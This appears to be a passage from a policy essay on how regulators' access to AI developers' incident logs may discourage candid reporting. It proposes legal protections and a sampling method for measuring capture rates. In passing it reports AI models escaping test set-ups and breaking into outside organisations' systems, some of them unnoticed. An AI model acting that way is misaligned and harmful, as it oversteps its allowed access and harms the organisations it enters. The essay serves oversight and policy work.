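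AI engineers have no licence to lose, so a regulator can't end their careers as a nursing board can, but they may still have reasons to hold back from an outside reviewer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) lists several, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the wish to protect their pay. The paper draws mostly on research in other workplaces, so the size of the effect at AI developers is unknown.

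Suppose an engineer would forfeit $2 million in shares if her employer dismissed her. If a report raises the chance of dismissal by 0.1 percentage points, its expected cost to her is $2,000, more than the $1,500 that the nurse in the earlier example expected to gain from reporting. The engineer also probably has no union to negotiate protection for her. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that unions help run some of American aviation's voluntary reporting programmes but barely exist in the AI industry.

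Companies have their own reasons not to report incidents, because a report can reveal how a developer trains its models and bad news can frighten investors. Wei and Heim think competition may make AI developers less willing than airlines to share information. Banks are the closest comparison for commercial secrets. Nuclear plants are a better guide to how staff might react to an embedded inspector, and workers there mostly said they feared their managers.

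### Limit how inspectors can use an entry

Incident reports from Dutch air traffic controllers fell by 42% after prosecutors charged three controllers. Reports from Danish pilots rose by more than 75% after a law gave the pilots immunity and confidentiality. The law on AI developers' logs should therefore bar inspectors from using an entry against the person who wrote it, or passing it to anyone who would, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

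An inspector's personal assurance is not enough, because it doesn't bind a court. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

If investigators can't use reports to punish people, some careless people will escape punishment, as the FAA complained when it offered pilots immunity. Fewer should escape at an AI developer, because investigators can often use the machine records instead of an engineer's report. But that also weakens the engineer's protection, since they learn from her report which records to look at. The law could require the authority to show that it learned of the incident some other way. Dutch prosecutors already work under a similar rule for unintentional violations.

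Limits on inspectors also don't stop an employer from dismissing someone, as Vaught's hospital did. Developers would need their own just culture policy, and inspectors could ask staff in private whether managers follow it, as inspectors do at nuclear plants.

### Punish concealment more than the incident

Italian banks reported suspicious customers more often after an inspection mainly when the inspectors took action against the bank. A regulator could similarly impose a heavy fine on a developer that hides an incident, and a small fine or none on a developer that reports one promptly. It should fine the company rather than individual engineers, who would have reason to log every trivial fault if they were personally liable for every omission.

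Penalties of this kind need clear definitions. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited vague rules on which documents about defects they had to hand over. One company denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled its cars for it. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had stolen the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

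The main drawback is defensive reporting. A more serious objection is that a developer has less reason to prevent incidents if it pays nothing for them. The regulator can reduce this problem by waiving only the punitive part of a fine, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does, while requiring the developer to fix the fault and compensate anyone harmed.

A developer could also avoid the penalty for concealing incidents by never looking for them, so the ban has to come with a duty to look.

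### Don't reward a short log

Reported injury rates fell by 5% to 14% at American factories that could avoid a full inspection by having a low rate. Inspectors should not visit an AI developer less often because its log is short, and the developer should not pay managers more for having fewer incidents. Homewood and colleagues suggest bonuses for complying with safety rules, but these could do harm if the company measured compliance by counting incidents.

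Inspectors who ignore the number of entries in a log lose a quick way of deciding where to look. That matters little when they are choosing among a handful of developers, but more when they are choosing among the many teams inside one. Counts are also hard to ignore. An inspector who sees 300 entries from one developer and 40 from another will probably form an opinion about them, whatever the rules are.

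Inspectors would get a more informative number if they found a sample of incidents in the raw records and checked what share of them appear in the log. A developer can't raise this share by adding trivial entries, only by recording more of what happened. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a standard rating could help readers compare developers, and such a rating would be much safer if it used this share instead of the raw count.

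### Keep entries secret and publish the lessons

Reports to the Danish regulator halved after freedom of information law forced their release, but publishing anonymised totals had no visible effect. An AI developer's log should therefore be exempt from public records requests, and the regulator should publish summaries.

When the log is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the inspector is doing a good job. Critics of bank supervision make the same complaint. The regulator can make it harder to guess which developer a summary describes by combining several months of reports and describing the hazard instead of the event. For example, it could warn every developer to check test machines for live internet connections without saying whose machine had one.

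CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot's critique of an industry proposal, notes that NASA keeps individual reports confidential but makes its database and safety bulletins public. The pilot also warns against treating a company's embarrassment as a safety reason for secrecy. Secrecy also shouldn't stop victims from learning that a model has broken into their systems, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed.

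Inspectors can publish more about their own findings than about the log. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers be able to remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make them look bad. An engineer who recognises her own words in such a report may write less next time, so evaluators should cite machine records instead where they can.

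*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a way to enforce limits on research with stronger protection for trade secrets. An AI system would screen a developer's code, experiment logs and documents, and show human inspectors only possible violations. The proposal was not designed for reading incident logs, and applying it to them would hide much of the context that makes a frank entry useful. Inspectors would also have to trust that the system had screened everything and that nobody had manipulated it. The paper acknowledges both difficulties.

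### Give voluntary reports a separate recipient

Pilots sent roughly ten times as many reports once NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient. Wei and Heim argue that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often need opposite designs, so each may need its own system. An engineer could then report a near miss to a body that cannot punish anyone, while the inspector continued to read the company's log.

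This arrangement requires running a second system, and the inspector may never see some of the frankest reports. A trusted recipient is also evidently not enough to make such a system succeed. The American rail regulator modelled one on aviation's and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

Pilots could write to NASA whether or not their airline approved, but the rail system depended on companies joining. A system for AI should therefore accept reports directly from engineers, and the law should override any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports.

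It isn't obvious who the recipient should be. The United States has a federal AI centre in the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A non-profit such as METR would be further from politics but couldn't promise legal immunity. Lawfare describes several 2026 proposals for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body might have the technical staff, but if it could also discipline AI developers, their engineers would have the same reason to distrust it as pilots had to distrust the FAA.

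### Tell people what their reports changed

Japanese hospitals that searched for the underlying causes of incidents received more reports than those that didn't. An AI developer could tell each reporter within a few weeks what it had fixed, or why it had decided to do nothing. Inspectors could check a sample of entries to see whether it did.

Giving feedback on reports takes engineers' time, and a detailed reply may spread information that the company wants to restrict. The evidence is also mostly correlational. But feedback takes few resources compared with the other measures, and it doesn't depend on staff trusting a legal promise. Fixing reported faults is worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to more reports.

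### What current proposals choose

In August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a company would file a confidential report within four business days, and preliminary findings would become public after 30.

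SAFE offers confidentiality and a recipient that isn't a regulator, but it doesn't limit how reports can be used. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that it has no formal safe harbour, or legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. TinyFish expects companies to hold back because litigants could demand the records, but an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Both could be right, because a company can join an exchange and still send it reports with little detail.

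Other proposals give government a larger role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models. It says government could keep reports confidential, and that safe harbours may make people more willing to file them. California's later law adopted the confidentiality but not the safe harbour. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary federal hub inspired partly by NASA's system.

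The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary briefings, in which developers and officials agree on what is useful to share. These briefings may be frank, but the developer decides what to mention, so they can't replace access to the log.

Proposals for embedded evaluators would give outsiders the most access to a company. Charnock and colleagues would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to incident logs, staff and internal messages. They accept that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. The safe harbour they discuss protects evaluators from being sued for their work, but it does not protect an engineer who admits a mistake to an evaluator.

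| Proposal | Who reads the reports | Legal protection | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | An industry exchange | No safe harbour | Preliminary findings after 30 days |
| *The California Report* | Government | Safe harbours suggested | Reports can stay confidential |
| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators inside the company | Safe harbour for evaluators | Detailed reports at least quarterly |

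Embedded evaluation has begun on a small scale. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring involved one person for three weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI first provided.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have also told the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

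These evaluators can't fine anyone, so staff may be franker with them than with a government inspector. Wills argues for government supervision instead in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Under the LessWrong essay's proposal, which builds on his work, supervisors could question staff and demand almost any document. According to the essay, Wills would also let them delay or block a model.

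The essay concedes that staff could still "have a quiet word in person" and that supervisors would depend on information the company had selected, but it argues that evasion is an even bigger problem for every other kind of regulation. That is a good answer to concerns about what the regulator learns. It doesn't address the harm to the company, which also loses information when its engineers stop writing things down.

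### How to measure whether access has chilled reporting

Inspectors could use machine records to measure chilling at an AI developer better than was possible in most of the older cases. They could take a random sample of test runs and other model activity from before they gained access to the log, and search it for incidents without looking at what staff had reported. They would then check how many of those incidents were in the log, and do the same for a period after access began.

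Suppose they find 200 incidents in each period. Staff had logged 120 of the first 200 but only 90 of the second.

| | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found in raw records | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, already in the log | 120 | 90 |
| Estimated capture rate | 60% | 45% |
| All incidents that occurred | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total log entries | 600 | 900 |

The capture rate has fallen by 15 percentage points. Because this comes from a sample, the true fall could be larger or smaller. The usual 95% interval is

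15 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 15 ± 10 points

so the fall is probably between about 5 and 25 points. Yet the log has grown by half, because twice as many incidents occurred. A developer that looked only at the number of entries could sincerely announce that its reporting culture had improved.

Small falls are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, inspectors would need about 1,500 incidents from each period. They would need more if many incidents had the same cause, such as one faulty test set-up producing dozens of escapes that staff either all log or all miss.

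The capture rate could fall for reasons unrelated to inspectors, such as new models failing in ways that staff don't recognise or a busy team falling behind on its paperwork. To check, inspectors could start reading some teams' logs a few months before others' and compare the two groups. Engineers talk to each other, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of inspectors' access. Inspectors should also use the same search software for the periods before and after they start reading the logs, since a better tool would find obscure incidents that staff had never noticed.

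Inspectors can use the same sample to check whether entries have become less frank. Suppose independent reviewers judge that 40 of the 120 logged incidents from the first period were serious, and staff had labelled 36 of those 40 as serious. In the second period, reviewers judge that 30 of the 90 were serious, but staff had labelled only 18 of those 30 as serious. The share of serious incidents labelled correctly has fallen from 90% to 60%, which would suggest that staff were understating the severity of incidents they did report.

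This audit can't detect events that leave no machine record, such as a manager telling an engineer to skip a safety check. Staff who are afraid will hide those events first, so the audit will tend to understate how much regulator access discourages candid reporting. Confidential interviews could help, and so could comparing the log with what engineers tell the separate recipient.

Inspectors can reconstruct a baseline from before they had access if the developer has kept its raw records and a dated copy of the log that nobody can alter. Developers that are about to admit outside auditors could save both now with little effort.
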